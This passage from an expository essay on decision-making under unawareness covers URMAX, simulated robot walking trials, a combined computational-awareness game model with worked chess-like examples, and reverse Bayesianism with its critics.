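Now suppose the tribe becomes introspective and values each day at 0.9 times the day before. Performing the ritual forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Skipping it once and then resuming is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 if the sun fails to rise as predicted. If the ritual itself never leads to a surprise, skipping it is worthwhile when

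ξ*v*\* + 81(1 − ξ) > 90, or equivalently ξ(*v*\* − 81) > 9.

This is the basic rule again, where the tribe expects to lose 9 today by experimenting. It should experiment only if *v*\* is above 171 when the chance of a surprise is 0.1, or above 99 when the chance is 0.5. A higher payoff from the ritual would raise both thresholds, which fits the paper's observation that surprises are attractive mainly when the familiar options are poor.

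The formula shows how the guesses affect the choice, but it doesn't make them more reliable. The agent can revise ξ after each observation, but she also has to supply the rule for revising it. Using the same *v*\* for every action is a strong simplification. A chess player, for example, would expect to gain more from a surprise in an attack on the king than from one in a quiet corner of the board.

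### A decision process with an action for exploring

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) focus on the chance of discovering a new move. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which one decision maker repeatedly chooses an action. Each action earns a reward and moves her to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the current state.

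In their version, she is initially aware of only some of the actions, but she can always choose a special action called *explore*. Exploring leaves her in the same state and may reveal a new action. In chess, exploring corresponds to thinking. An attempt that finds nothing can have a lower reward than one that succeeds, because it wastes time.

The discovery probability *D*(*j*, *t*) is the chance that attempt number *t* reveals a missing action, given that *j* actions are missing and the previous *t* − 1 attempts have failed. Halpern and colleagues interpret it as the decision maker's own estimate. She can make this estimate without knowing how many actions are missing, by asking herself how likely she would be to find one if there were, say, three.

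How *D* changes with *t* depends on what she is looking for and how she searches. If she is looking for the power button on a new phone, every place she rules out makes the next one more promising. If she is looking for a mathematical proof, each failure may make her doubt that one exists. If she tests possibilities at random, her chance of success on each try stays the same.

When the chance of success rises with each failed check, she needs to evaluate the whole search, because following the basic rule and considering only the next check can make her give up too soon. Suppose the button is equally likely to be in any of ten places, finding it adds 6 to her payoff, and each check subtracts 1. The first check has an expected gain of 0.6, which is less than the 1 it subtracts. But if she keeps checking until she finds the button, she needs 5.5 checks on average, so her expected net gain is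 0.5.

When the chance of success falls with each failure, she can safely decide whether to continue by considering only the next attempt. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she has missed one useful action. If it exists, each attempt finds it with probability 0.1. Finding it raises her payoff by 50, and each attempt lowers her payoff by 1. After *t* failures, the probability that the action exists is 0.9ᵗ/(1 + 0.9ᵗ). After 13 failures this is about 0.20, so another attempt has an expected gain of 1.01, just enough to outweigh the loss of 1. After 14 failures the expected gain is 0.93, and she should stop.

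### One action left to find

Halpern and colleagues also ask whether a search will succeed if the decision maker never gives up. In their simplest case, she has one action and knows that exactly one other exists. She knows that action's reward but not what the action is. They compare her to a mathematician who knows how valuable a proof of a famous conjecture would be.

The probability that *t* attempts all fail is

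(1 − *D*(1,1)) × (1 − *D*(1,2)) × … × (1 − *D*(1,*t*)).

If *D*(1,*t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)², each factor splits into two fractions, and almost all the terms cancel, leaving a product of (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)). This is above one half for every *t*, so her chance of finding the action is below one half however long she searches.

If *D*(1,*t*) = 1/(*t* + 1), the probability that the first *t* attempts all fail is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × *t*/(*t* + 1) = 1/(*t* + 1), which is 1% after 99 attempts. If the chance of success is instead 0.1 on every attempt, the probability is 0.9ᵗ, which first falls below 1% after 44 attempts.

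| Chance of success on attempt *t* | Attempts for 90% success | Attempts for 99% success | Chance of success if she never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 44 | 1 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 9 | 99 | 1 |
| 1/((*t* + 1) ln(*t* + 1)) | 9 | about 14 billion | 1 |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | impossible | impossible | ½ |

The third row shows that early progress can be a poor guide to later progress. Nine attempts give a 90% chance of success in both the second and third rows, but to reach 99% she needs 90 more attempts in the second row and billions more in the third.

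### When a player can learn to play well

If the sum *D*(1,1) + *D*(1,2) + … grows without limit, the search eventually succeeds. The probability that *t* attempts all fail is at most *e* raised to the power of minus the sum of the first *t* terms, so it shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, the probability of failure always stays above some positive number. For example, if *D*(1,*t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)², the sum is only about 0.645, so the search may fail forever.

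Halpern and colleagues use this to establish when a decision maker can learn to play near-optimally. This means that her average reward eventually comes as close as she likes to the best that someone who knew every action could achieve, with a probability as close to 1 as she likes. If the sum is finite and the missing actions might be better than the known ones, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play, even if she knows how many actions are missing and the highest possible reward. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm they call URMAX succeeds without either piece of information.

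How fast the sum grows also determines how long learning takes. If the sum of the first *T* terms grows at least as fast as a multiple of ln *T*, URMAX learns in polynomial time. If it grows only as fast as ln(ln *T*), as in the third row of the table, any algorithm may need exponential time. Halpern and colleagues prove lower bounds on the learning time that nearly match URMAX's, so no algorithm could learn much faster.

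#### How URMAX decides when to stop exploring

URMAX extends RMAX, an earlier algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz. RMAX assigns the highest possible reward to every action that the decision maker hasn't tried often enough to know its effects. This makes unfamiliar actions attractive, so she tries them until she knows what they do. RMAX works only if she already knows which actions exist.

URMAX adds a limit on exploring in each state. The decision maker explores until the values of *D*(1,*t*) add up to ln(4*N*/δ), where *N* is an upper limit on the number of states and δ is the overall risk of failure she accepts. If there is an action she hasn't discovered, that many attempts will reveal one with probability at least 1 − δ/(4*N*). URMAX then assigns exploring a reward of minus infinity in that state, so she doesn't explore there again.

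This limit makes her search longer than necessary. To be 99% sure of finding one missing action, she would continue until the sum reached ln 100, or about 4.6. With a constant chance of 0.1, that takes 47 attempts instead of the 44 she needs. With a chance of 1/(*t* + 1), it takes 152 instead of 99.

If the decision maker doesn't know the number of states, the number of actions or the highest reward, she can use URMAX, which starts with low guesses and keeps raising them. After each round of exploring, she uses the best policy she has found for long enough that the next round hardly affects her average reward. Her policy is very likely to be near-optimal from some point on, but she never finds out that she has reached that point, so she keeps exploring forever.

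She can do this because only her long-run average matters, and a finite period of poor results doesn't change it. In a game with a fixed end, she has to stop looking at some point. Suppose her known action earns 1 per turn, the missing one earns 2, and each attempt to find it uses a turn and succeeds with probability 0.1. With *n* turns left, an attempt gives up 1 for a 0.1 chance of gaining an extra 1 on each of the other *n* − 1 turns, so it is worthwhile only if at least 12 turns remain.

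### Teaching a simulated robot to walk

*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) applied URMAX to a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joint motors. The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, 5 metres away, and any way of moving counted as walking. Each action was a sequence of four joint positions and lasted about half a second. Rong and colleagues called an action useful if it moved the robot without making it fall over. They treated the robot as unaware of the useful actions it hadn't yet found, and it explored by trying out potential actions.

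In two of the three trials, the robot tried potential actions at random. Six leg joints could each take two positions in one trial and three in the other. Before the third trial, a human expert provided hints, including a sequence of movement directions that resembled human walking, an action for standing up, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The expert also suggested allowing ten positions for the ankles. Each trial ran for 24 hours.

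| | Random, two positions | Random, three positions | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential actions | 16.8 million | 282 billion | 6.6 trillion |
| Useful actions found | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| Best average progress per action | 4.3 cm | 6.8 cm | 8.4 cm |

Across the three trials, the robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling. The fastest was to walk backwards. For comparison, Rong and colleagues ran two simpler methods for 24 hours each. The first tried random sequences of actions, and never got the robot further than 0.342 metres before it fell. The second found useful actions and repeated each of them, which produced one stable way of walking, at 0.0058 metres per second.

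The results show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence about why. Rong and colleagues ran each condition only once. The trial with hints also allowed more ankle positions, so it isn't clear how much the hints contributed. They write that the robot found more useful actions when its joints could take more positions, but their own figures show that the number fell from 131 to 89. They also report the best result as 0.084 metres per second, but their table gives the same number in metres per action. If the table is right, the speed would be about twice as high, because each action lasted half a second. Both speeds are below 0.341 metres per second, which was the fastest known walking speed for this type of robot.

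The trials also show the limits of the theorems. Testing actions at random gives a constant chance of success, so the sum of the *D*(1,*t*) is infinite and the robot will eventually find everything. But if one useful action is left among 282 billion, the robot needs about 1.3 trillion attempts for a 99% chance of finding it. Rong and colleagues prove that if a teacher keeps the chance of a discovery above some fixed level, the learning time depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of potential ones. They also report that the robot did worse with bad advice than with random testing.

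### Opponents who act during the search

The decision processes have only one player, so the missing action is still there however long she takes to find it. In a game, an opponent may remove it while she is thinking. Suppose there is a 5% chance that he does so after each failed attempt. If each attempt has a constant 0.1 chance of success, she finds the action in time with probability 0.69. If the chance is 1/(*t* + 1) on attempt *t*, the probability is 0.89, because she is much more likely to succeed in the first few attempts.

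Without an opponent, the constant chance was the better of the two for reaching 99%. With one, even a chance of 1/(*t* + 1)² gives her a 44% chance of success, not far below the 50% she would have with unlimited time. Whether the sum of the *D*(1,*t*) is infinite therefore matters much less when an opponent can end the search, and her chance of finding something early matters most.

The gain from a discovery is also harder to estimate in a game than in a decision process, where an action has the same effects whenever the player uses it. A new move's value in a game depends on how the other players reply, and they may be searching for new moves too. An opponent who notices her thinking for a long time may guess that she is in trouble or has seen something. He can also make a discovery less likely by hiding a move from her, or more likely by using it where she can see it.

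RMAX was originally designed for games between two players with directly opposed interests, so it may be possible to extend URMAX to such games. But Halpern, Rong and Saxena's theorems cover only a single decision maker. Halpern and colleagues' paper on causal models also leaves games to future work, including how one agent might use these ideas to mislead another.

### Whether a player can know that the search is complete

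The robot's potential actions were all on a list, but it couldn't test them all. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that unawareness can be an inability to compute. If this is true of unawareness in general, then every overlooked move is like an untested item on such a list, and a player who is unaware of something has carried out only part of a long computation that would eventually produce every relevant move and consideration.

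This view offers an attractive stopping rule. The player can stop computing once she has shown that nothing the computation could still produce would change her choice, even though there are many things she hasn't thought of.

Whether she can show this depends on the order in which the considerations arrive. Suppose she is comparing two moves, and each consideration adds to or subtracts from the lead of one over the other. If each consideration is at most half as large as the one before, all the later ones together can't exceed the size of the latest one she has weighed. For example, if the first adds 8 and the second subtracts 3, the lead is 5 and the rest can change it by at most 3, so she can stop there.

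If considerations can arrive in any order, she never reaches such a point. A hundred small considerations in favour of a move don't rule out a large one against it. In Black's chess position, for example, advancing the pawn looks better and better until the fourth move, which is checkmate. Searching nearby moves first is natural, but it doesn't put the most important consequences first.

In an example from Halpern and colleagues, the actions are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to some highest number, and *D*(*j*, *t*) = 1/(*t* + *j*), so the probability that *t* attempts all fail is *j*/(*t* + *j*). If the decision maker knows that at most ten actions are missing, she can be 99% confident after 990 failures in a row that nothing is left. If she has no upper limit, no number of failures is reassuring, because with 9*t* actions missing she would still fail *t* times in a row with probability 0.9,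 and the best missing action could be worth ten times as much as anything she has found.

This example assumes that an action is harder to find when more actions are missing, which Halpern and colleagues themselves call strange. Without this assumption, the decision maker can use the stopping rule in URMAX, which doesn't require her to know how many actions are missing. But the rule gives her only a probability, which is correct only if her estimate of *D*(1,*t*) is correct.

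A decision maker who tests a known, finite list of possibilities at random can calculate *D*(1,*t*) from the list's length. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter by trying combinations of control settings. If she tests them one by one, she can be certain when she has finished. A player who suspects that her opponent has a move she has never thought of can't count the possibilities she has yet to check, so she has to decide when to stop by guessing how likely she was to have found the move by then.

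## Building a model in which computing reveals a move

In a machine game, thinking lowers a player's payoff but can't reveal a move that was missing from the tree. In a game with awareness, players can discover a move, but the analyst decides when this happens, and finding it doesn't lower their payoff. Combining the two frameworks would give a model in which thinking lowers a player's payoff and may reveal a new move.

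No published model appears to fully represent how computing can reveal a move. The closest is a sketch at the end of *Algorithmic Rationality*, where Halpern and Pass describe an approach they were exploring in 2014. Each player starts with a few programs, and knows what they do and roughly how long they run. One of these programs consists of thinking. Running it may give him more programs to choose from or improve his estimates of probabilities, payoffs and running times. He stops when he believes he has enough good alternatives, and he can return to thinking at any time. Halpern and Pass argue that such a player can be making a best response even while he is still generating alternatives. They planned to explore the connection with awareness, but the sketch contains no definitions or results.

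*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) also treats discovery as a process. It describes its equilibrium as the result of players discovering features of the game while they learn how their opponents behave. The players make these discoveries by playing the game, not by spending resources to think about it.

The construction below is therefore original. It combines parts of machine games with parts of games with awareness, and nobody has proved general results about it.

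### Joining the two frameworks

The analyst starts with an underlying game *G* that contains every move anyone can make. Each player uses a machine *M*, and each pair (*M*, *s*) of a machine and its state is an information set, as in machine games. Here *s* denotes the state because *q* will stand for a probability.

The model adds a rule α that gives each state an awareness level. The set α(*M*, *s*) contains the histories of *G* that the player is aware of when her machine *M* is in state *s*. It follows that her awareness is the same at every point of an information set, a condition Halpern and Rêgo had to impose separately.

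This rule requires deciding what it means to have a move in mind. A machine can write a move on its work tape and then enter a state that doesn't reflect it, like a person who makes a note and forgets it. Under α, the player is unaware of the move until the machine reads the note and changes state. Her information could also include the symbols that the machine is about to read. Including them makes no difference in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, but it could matter here because it would change when she becomes aware of the move.

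The perceived game *G*ₛ consists of the histories in α(*M*, *s*) and any moves by nature that represent the player's doubts about what others have noticed. The analyst must specify those doubts separately, because α doesn't determine them.

Each step of the machine lowers the player's payoff by a fixed amount. At every state, her machine must then satisfy

*U*(*M* | *s*, *G*ₛ) ≥ *U*((*M*, *s*, *M*′) | *s*, *G*ₛ)

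for every machine *M*′ that uses only moves she has in mind at *s*. As before, (*M*, *s*, *M*′) runs like *M* until it reaches *s* and like *M*′ from then on. *U* is her expected payoff in the game she perceives, given how she expects the others to play. If her machine might discover something later, she can't calculate what would follow, so she has to put an estimate in its place.

When players never forget and can take only a limited number of thinking steps, the analyst can treat those steps as ordinary moves in the underlying game. Halpern and Rêgo's theorem should then guarantee a generalised Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover players who determine their own information sets by choosing a machine. Games with such players may have no equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors when randomising lowers a player's payoff.

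### Adding thought to the small example

In the small example, A gets 1 from playing down. If she plays across, she gets 2 when B replies with down and 0 when he replies with across. Suppose A is initially unaware of B's down move. Before she moves, she can think, which lowers her payoff by *c* and reveals the move with probability *q*. If she finds it, she believes with probability *p* that B is unaware of it.

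The probability *q* reflects the analyst's uncertainty about where the move lies in A's search. A's machine might generate candidate replies for B one at a time and check each against the rules. If there are ten candidates in random order, one of them is the overlooked move, and A has time to check five, then *q* is 0.5.

| State of A's machine | B's moves that A has in mind | What A does |
|---|---|---|
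| Start | across | thinks if her estimate of the gain exceeds *c*, otherwise plays down |
| Nothing found, no time left | across | plays down |
| Move found | across and down | plays across if *p* is below ½, otherwise plays down |

If A finds the move and *p* is below one half, she plays across and earns 2(1 − *p*) on average. That is 1 − 2*p* more than she would have earned from down. Since she finds the move with probability *q*, thinking pays if

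*q*(1 − 2*p*) > *c*.

With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, the results are:

| | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the move once found | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average gain from thinking | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average gain after the cost | 0.2 | −0.1 |

At *p* = 0.3, A does equally well whether or not she thinks. If *p* is one half or more, finding the move does not help her, because she plays *down* whether or not she finds it.

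Only a modeller who knows the whole tree can do this calculation, and it assumes that *p* is accurate. If B is in fact certain to know about his move, A gets 2 from playing across. Thinking then gains her an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3, whether she believes *p* is 0.1 or 0.4.

Suppose instead that each of the five checks subtracts 0.04 from A's payoff and that she stops when she finds the move. She makes four checks on average, so the expected deduction for thinking is 0.16 instead of 0.2. Thinking still isn't worthwhile at *p* = 0.4.

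At *p* = 0.4, A's thinking would raise B's expected payoff from 1 to 1.8 and lower her own by 0.1. If B knows about his down move, he can do even better by mentioning it. A then learns both that the move exists and that he knows about it, so she plays across and they get (2,3).

Suppose B has overlooked his own move too, and searches for it after A plays across, with the same chance *q* of success. Then *p* = 1 − *q*, and thinking is worthwhile for A if *q*(2*q* − 1) > *c*. With *c* = 0.2, *q* must be above about 0.65. At *q* = 0.5, A gains nothing from finding the move, because B is as likely to miss it as to find it.

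### Why A has to guess

A can't do the modeller's calculation before she thinks, because she would need to know that B has a down move, its payoffs and how likely he is to have overlooked it, and then she would have nothing left to discover.

Under Foo and Schipper's conditions on information sets, a player never expects a discovery. A would therefore expect thinking only to lower her payoff by *c*, so she would never think.

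A has a reason to think only if she suspects that she is missing something, as the introspective agent described by Halpern and colleagues does. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) gives an example of how vague this suspicion can be. A column player has overlooked one of the row player's three moves. She can consider that they may not be playing the two-move game she has in mind, but she can't break that possibility down into more specific ones. She is also unaware that she is unaware of the missing move, because thinking about that unawareness would require thinking of the move.

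A therefore has to apply the basic search rule to rough guesses. She thinks if *rg* is above *c*, where *r* is her guess at the chance of finding something useful and *g* is her guess at its value. If *r* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, then *rg* is 0.15 and she doesn't think, which is a mistake if *p* is 0.1. If *r* is 0.5 instead, *rg* rises to 0.25 and she thinks, which is a mistake if *p* is 0.4.

No estimate leads her to the right choice in both cases, because the probability *p* concerns a move she hasn't thought of and so can't affect her estimate. She must think in both cases or in neither. She can do better only if she observes something correlated with *p*, such as how experienced B is.

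If the two cases are equally common, A gains an average of 0.05 per game by always thinking. An analyst can use averages like this to judge a rule of thumb over a class of games. An experienced player might adopt the same rule because it has worked, without being able to derive it.

### Forgetting a discovery

Awareness models and machine games treat memory in conflicting ways. Players in awareness models never lose awareness of a move, and Foo and Schipper's conditions also prevent them from expecting to lose it. In a machine game, however, forgetting a move can be rational.

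Suppose A has found B's down move and will play the same game against a second opponent, again with *p* = 0.1. Remembering the move until then requires an extra state, which lowers her payoff by *m*. If she remembers it, she gains 0.8 in the second game. If she forgets it and thinks again, she gains 0.2 on average, so forgetting is better when *m* is above 0.6.

Once she has forgotten, though, she must again guess whether thinking is worthwhile. If her guess is too low, she won't think again and will lose the whole 0.8, so she should forget only if *m* is above 0.8. Either way, she may rationally plan to become unaware of a move she now has in mind.

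Halpern and Rêgo let awareness shrink in their most general model, where a player can come to reject a history she used to consider possible. But they don't allow her to expect that she will consider a different set of histories in future, which rules out A's plan to forget. They still assume perfect recall within each game.

An analyst could restrict players to machines that never forget a discovered move. The existing theory would then apply more easily, but players would have to remember moves even when they would do better to forget them. Allowing them to forget moves would undermine Halpern and Rêgo's existence proof, which uses perfect recall to treat mixed and behaviour strategies as equivalent.

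A compromise is to let players forget what has happened but not which moves exist. A chess player who can't recall the last ten moves still knows how a knight moves. This compromise works less well when the discovery is a plan, because people often forget a combination they once worked out.

### Choosing a program before knowing what it will find

In a machine game, a player chooses her whole program at the start. The program has to cover every state, including the one the machine enters after finding B's down move. A can't write an instruction such as "play across, because B will probably play down" before she has thought of that move. The program is therefore another complete plan that an unaware player can't make.

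A can avoid part of the difficulty by choosing a general procedure that looks for replies, works out the best move against the ones it finds, and plays that move. Chess programs work like this, so their programmers don't have to foresee each position. A can choose such a procedure without having B's down move in mind. But to know whether it is her best program, she would need its expected payoff, which depends on what it will find.

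In the combined model, A therefore chooses instructions for the states she can foresee, and chooses again when a discovery puts her machine in a state with a new perceived game. Foo and Schipper have a similar device, which they call a *T*-partial game. It consists of a tree *T* and all the less detailed trees below it, and represents the situation of a player who can describe everything in *T* but nothing more. She can choose a partial strategy for those trees, and can conceive of more strategies as she becomes aware of more moves.

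A player who always chooses again can't commit to a plan. *Open minded updatelessness*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises this problem for AI agents that adopt an "updateless" policy, meaning they keep to the policy that looked best before they received new information. Competition to commit first might push such an agent to choose its policy before it is aware of important possibilities. The post discusses what the agent should do if it later becomes aware of one that would have changed its choice. In the small example, A would face the same question if she had promised to play down before discovering B's down move.

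### The cost of deciding whether to think

Machine games assume that players have enough experience to know what resources each program uses and which program is best. This assumption is hard to defend for A, who is looking for a move she has never seen and so can't have experience with it.

Halpern and Pass consider letting programs compute probabilities and payoffs as well as actions, and charging for that computation. Extending the definitions would be fairly easy, but it isn't clear which decision would be optimal for a player who has no probabilities or payoffs yet, or has probabilities only for broad possibilities. In 2019, *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* still left open how to charge for this computation and how the charges should affect equilibrium.

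Deducting payoff for these decisions could also lead to an infinite regress. Suppose estimating whether thinking is worthwhile lowers A's payoff by 0.05. At *p* = 0.1, her gain from thinking then falls from 0.2 to 0.15. But she can also ask whether the estimate is worth making. If answering that lowers her payoff by another 0.05, she can ask whether that question was worth answering, and so on. Four such steps, including the first estimate, use up the whole gain, and the sequence has no natural end.

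A player can end the regress only by following some rule without checking that it is worth following. In the combined model, A's rule is to compare *rg* with *c*, and nothing is deducted from her payoff for making this comparison. The analyst can test how well the rule performs, but A's behaviour is optimal only given the rule. An analyst who exempts a different step from the deduction may predict a different choice.

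A model can also reduce a player's payoff for holding complex beliefs, as Halpern and Pass suggest. Their example is a politician who needs a short explanation for what he does. A can easily justify playing down, because it gives her 1 whatever B does. To justify playing across, she needs a belief about what B has noticed and how he will respond. If forming that belief reduces her payoff by more than 1 − 2*p*, she plays down even after discovering B's move. At *p* = 0.4, a reduction just above 0.2 is enough.

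### What an opponent can learn from a pause

In the basic machine game, players learn nothing from each other's thinking time, because nobody acts until every machine has finished. In a game with several moves, B could respond to a long pause if the mediator told him how long A had taken. His machine could then enter one state after a quick move and another after a slow one.

If B already knows about his down move, A's pause doesn't affect his choice, because down is his best reply to across however long she took. If he has overlooked that move, he has reason to be puzzled. In the game he perceives, across gives A 0 and down gives her 1, so it makes no sense for her to think for a long time and then play across. He might suspect that she has seen something and look at his options again.

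Suppose an unaware B finds his down move in this way half the time, and A knows this. With *p* = 0.4, the chance that he is still unaware when he replies falls to 0.2. Thinking then gains A 0.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.3 on average, more than the 0.2 deducted for thinking. Thinking is now worthwhile because A helps B make the same discovery by using it.

When players' interests conflict, a player may want to hide how much she is thinking. She can do this by spending the same amount of time on every move, but then she wastes time on the easy ones. A model of this would have to lower her payoff for waiting as well as for computing.

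### Whether unawareness is a failure to compute

So far, A has been able to find B's move by thinking, which fits the computational reading of unawareness. For that reading, Halpern and Rêgo refer to a logic of awareness that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1988. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) describes the problem this logic was meant to solve. In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world that she can't rule out, so she knows every logical truth and every consequence of what she knows. For example, a chess player who knew the rules would also know whether White can force a win.

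Fagin and Halpern call this idealised knowledge implicit. An agent knows a statement φ explicitly if she knows it implicitly and is also aware of it:

*E*φ ↔ *I*φ ∧ *A*φ.

Here *E*, *I* and *A* stand for explicit knowledge, implicit knowledge and awareness. Being aware of a statement can mean being able to consider it or, on the computational reading, being able to work out whether it is true in the time available.

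Algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed in 1994, makes the computation explicit. An agent has a procedure for answering questions, and she knows a statement algorithmically if the procedure returns yes. If B's down move follows from rules that A already knows, A knows about it implicitly from the start, but she knows about it algorithmically only if her procedure can find it. This fits chess well, but the procedure has to be given a question, and A has no reason to ask about a move that has never occurred to her. The computational reading therefore also needs a procedure that produces the questions.

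Kubono and Tojo show that Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge can credit people with too much knowledge. In their example, two students have to say whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. Both have learned all the geometry they need, but one isn't thinking of the rule about exterior angles and can't complete the proof. Under the definition, she still explicitly knows the answer, because it follows from what she has learned and she can consider the statement that the angle is 30 degrees.

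The same thing can happen in the small example. Suppose the rules imply that B can play down, and A is sure that B will choose whatever is best for him. Then what she knows implies that playing across is better for her than playing down. She can consider that statement, so under the definition she explicitly knows it, even though she has overlooked the move that makes it true.

Kubono and Tojo solve this by treating two worlds as indistinguishable if they differ only in statements that the agent is unaware of. The student can't distinguish the real world from one where the step she is missing is false but the angle is still 30 degrees. She can't distinguish that second world from a third where the angle is different. She therefore can't rule out the third world, so she doesn't explicitly know the answer. The model describes what people know before or after a discovery, but Kubono and Tojo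 deliberately leave out how reasoning makes someone aware of something new.

They also leave out two other cases. In one, a chess player knows all the rules but misses a checkmate because there are too many lines to search. Kubono and Tojo attribute this to limited resources, which supports the computational reading for chess. In the other, you meet a cousin you never knew you had. You didn't know about this cousin even implicitly, so you couldn't have found out by reasoning.

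A player can be unaware of a legal move because she doesn't know all the rules. Suppose a chess player has never learned en passant, which lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one. She could search her entire game tree without finding this capture, because she builds the tree from rules that don't include it.

A defender of the computational reading could reply that the player can generate possible rules as well as possible moves. If her language can express the en passant rule, a program that lists every possible rule in order of length will eventually reach it. She will then have the capture in mind, which is all that awareness requires. This is a good reply, but listing the rules only turns her unawareness into uncertainty. She can't work out from the rules she knows whether the capture is legal, so she has to ask someone, read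 the rulebook or see an opponent do it. The list may also be too long to be useful, since there are about a trillion possible rules if each takes 40 binary digits to write down.

The reply is weaker when the player lacks a concept. Foo and Schipper describe unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A summary on Grantome of an earlier grant that supported Halpern and Rêgo's work likewise describes learning new concepts as a change in the agent's language. Listing every sentence in the player's old language might never produce the one she needs. The defender could give her a language as rich as a general programming language, which can express any rule a computer could follow. But she can't learn about a particular cousin or an enemy's new weapon from a string of symbols in that language unless something connects the string to that person or object.

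In the combined model, therefore, *q* can't always describe the whole discovery. A longer search can raise *q* if B's down move follows from rules that A knows, but if the move depends on a rule she has never heard of, thinking can at most suggest that it might be legal. Suppose she gives probability *u* to the move being legal, and *p* is 0.1 if it is. Across then earns her 2 × 0.9 × *u* on average, so she plays it only if *u* is above about 0.56. Below that, she plays down as before, and more thinking can help only if it gives her a reason to raise *u*.

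## Revising beliefs and plans after a discovery

A player who has just thought of a new move has to decide how likely it is, and Bayes' rule can't tell her. When new information excludes some possibilities, the rule has her share their probability among the rest. It never gives a positive probability to something that had none, such as a move she hadn't thought of. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, points out that philosophers have a range of arguments about how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities.

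### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. If π₀ stands for a player's probabilities before the discovery and π₁ for her probabilities afterwards, then

π₁(*E*)/π₁(*F*) = π₀(*E*)/π₀(*F*)

for any two possibilities *E* and *F* that she already had in mind and thought possible.

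Suppose she gives probability 0.6 to her opponent attacking and 0.4 to his defending. She then thinks of a third plan he might have and gives it 0.2. The other two share the remaining 0.8 in the old proportion, so they get 0.48 and 0.32. If she later rules out the third plan, Bayes' rule takes her back to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the proposal has "reverse" in its name. The proposal doesn't determine how much probability the new plan should get. If she had given it 0.5, the others would have fallen to 0.3 and 0.2.

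Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. They describe a state of the world by listing the consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. If the player discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, and she scales down the probabilities of the old four by the same factor to make room for the five new ones. If she discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. The probabilities of the two new states add up to that of the old one, so nothing she believed before has to change. One key assumption is that her ranking of lotteries with known prizes and odds doesn't depend on which acts she is aware of.

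The rule is of little use to A in the small example. Before she discovers B's down move, she is certain that he would reply with across, so she has no ratio to preserve. After the discovery, her beliefs should depend on B's payoffs and on how likely he is to have noticed the move himself. Suppose instead that B had two old replies, to which A assigned probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If down is his best reply and she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that he has overlooked it, she should assign 0.8 to down and 0.12 and 0.08 to the old replies. The ratio between the old replies stays the same, but only because her discovery doesn't change her beliefs about how an unaware B would choose.

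### When a discovery bears on the old possibilities

A discovery can also change how well the old possibilities explain what has already happened. Suppose a chess player faces an opponent who is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the opponent gives up a knight, seemingly for nothing. She thinks a weak player would do this by mistake 30% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, so she believes with probability 0.75 that he is weak. Then she notices that losing the knight opens the way to a winning attack for him. A weak player would never see it, but she estimates that a strong one would give up the knight on purpose 60% of the time.

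| Explanation | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A weak player made a mistake | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| A strong player made a mistake | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| A strong player did it on purpose | not considered | 0.6 |

She should now believe with probability 0.7 that he is strong. The discovery changes the ratio of the two probabilities, from weak being three times as likely as strong to weak being less than half as likely.

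This kind of dependence is the main objection to reverse Bayesianism. According to *Open minded updatelessness*, Anna Mahtani argues, as do Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, that becoming aware of something can be evidence for one old possibility over another. Steele and Stefánsson reject the general rule and the arguments for it but defend a more restricted principle, according to the abstract of a talk about their work at Stockholm University. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) argues that no plausible restriction gives the right results, and that the theory has to consider the attitudes people are disposed to have towards propositions they are not yet aware of. For the chess player, that could mean asking how likely she would have considered a deliberate sacrifice if someone had mentioned it before the game.

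A defender could answer that the chess player applied the rule to the wrong propositions. The two explanations she had in mind were a mistake by a weak player and a mistake by a strong one, and the ratio of their probabilities is still three to one. "He is strong" now also covers a possibility she hadn't considered. Roussos (2024) gives a related reply to Mahtani in *Awareness revision and belief extension*. He divides awareness growth into two stages, first revising the set of possibilities and then extending beliefs to it, and argues that her cases show we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

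This defence is reasonable, but it makes the rule less useful. To know which ratios to keep, the chess player had to work out what her old beliefs were about and how likely each kind of player was to give up the knight. She could then calculate all three probabilities directly.

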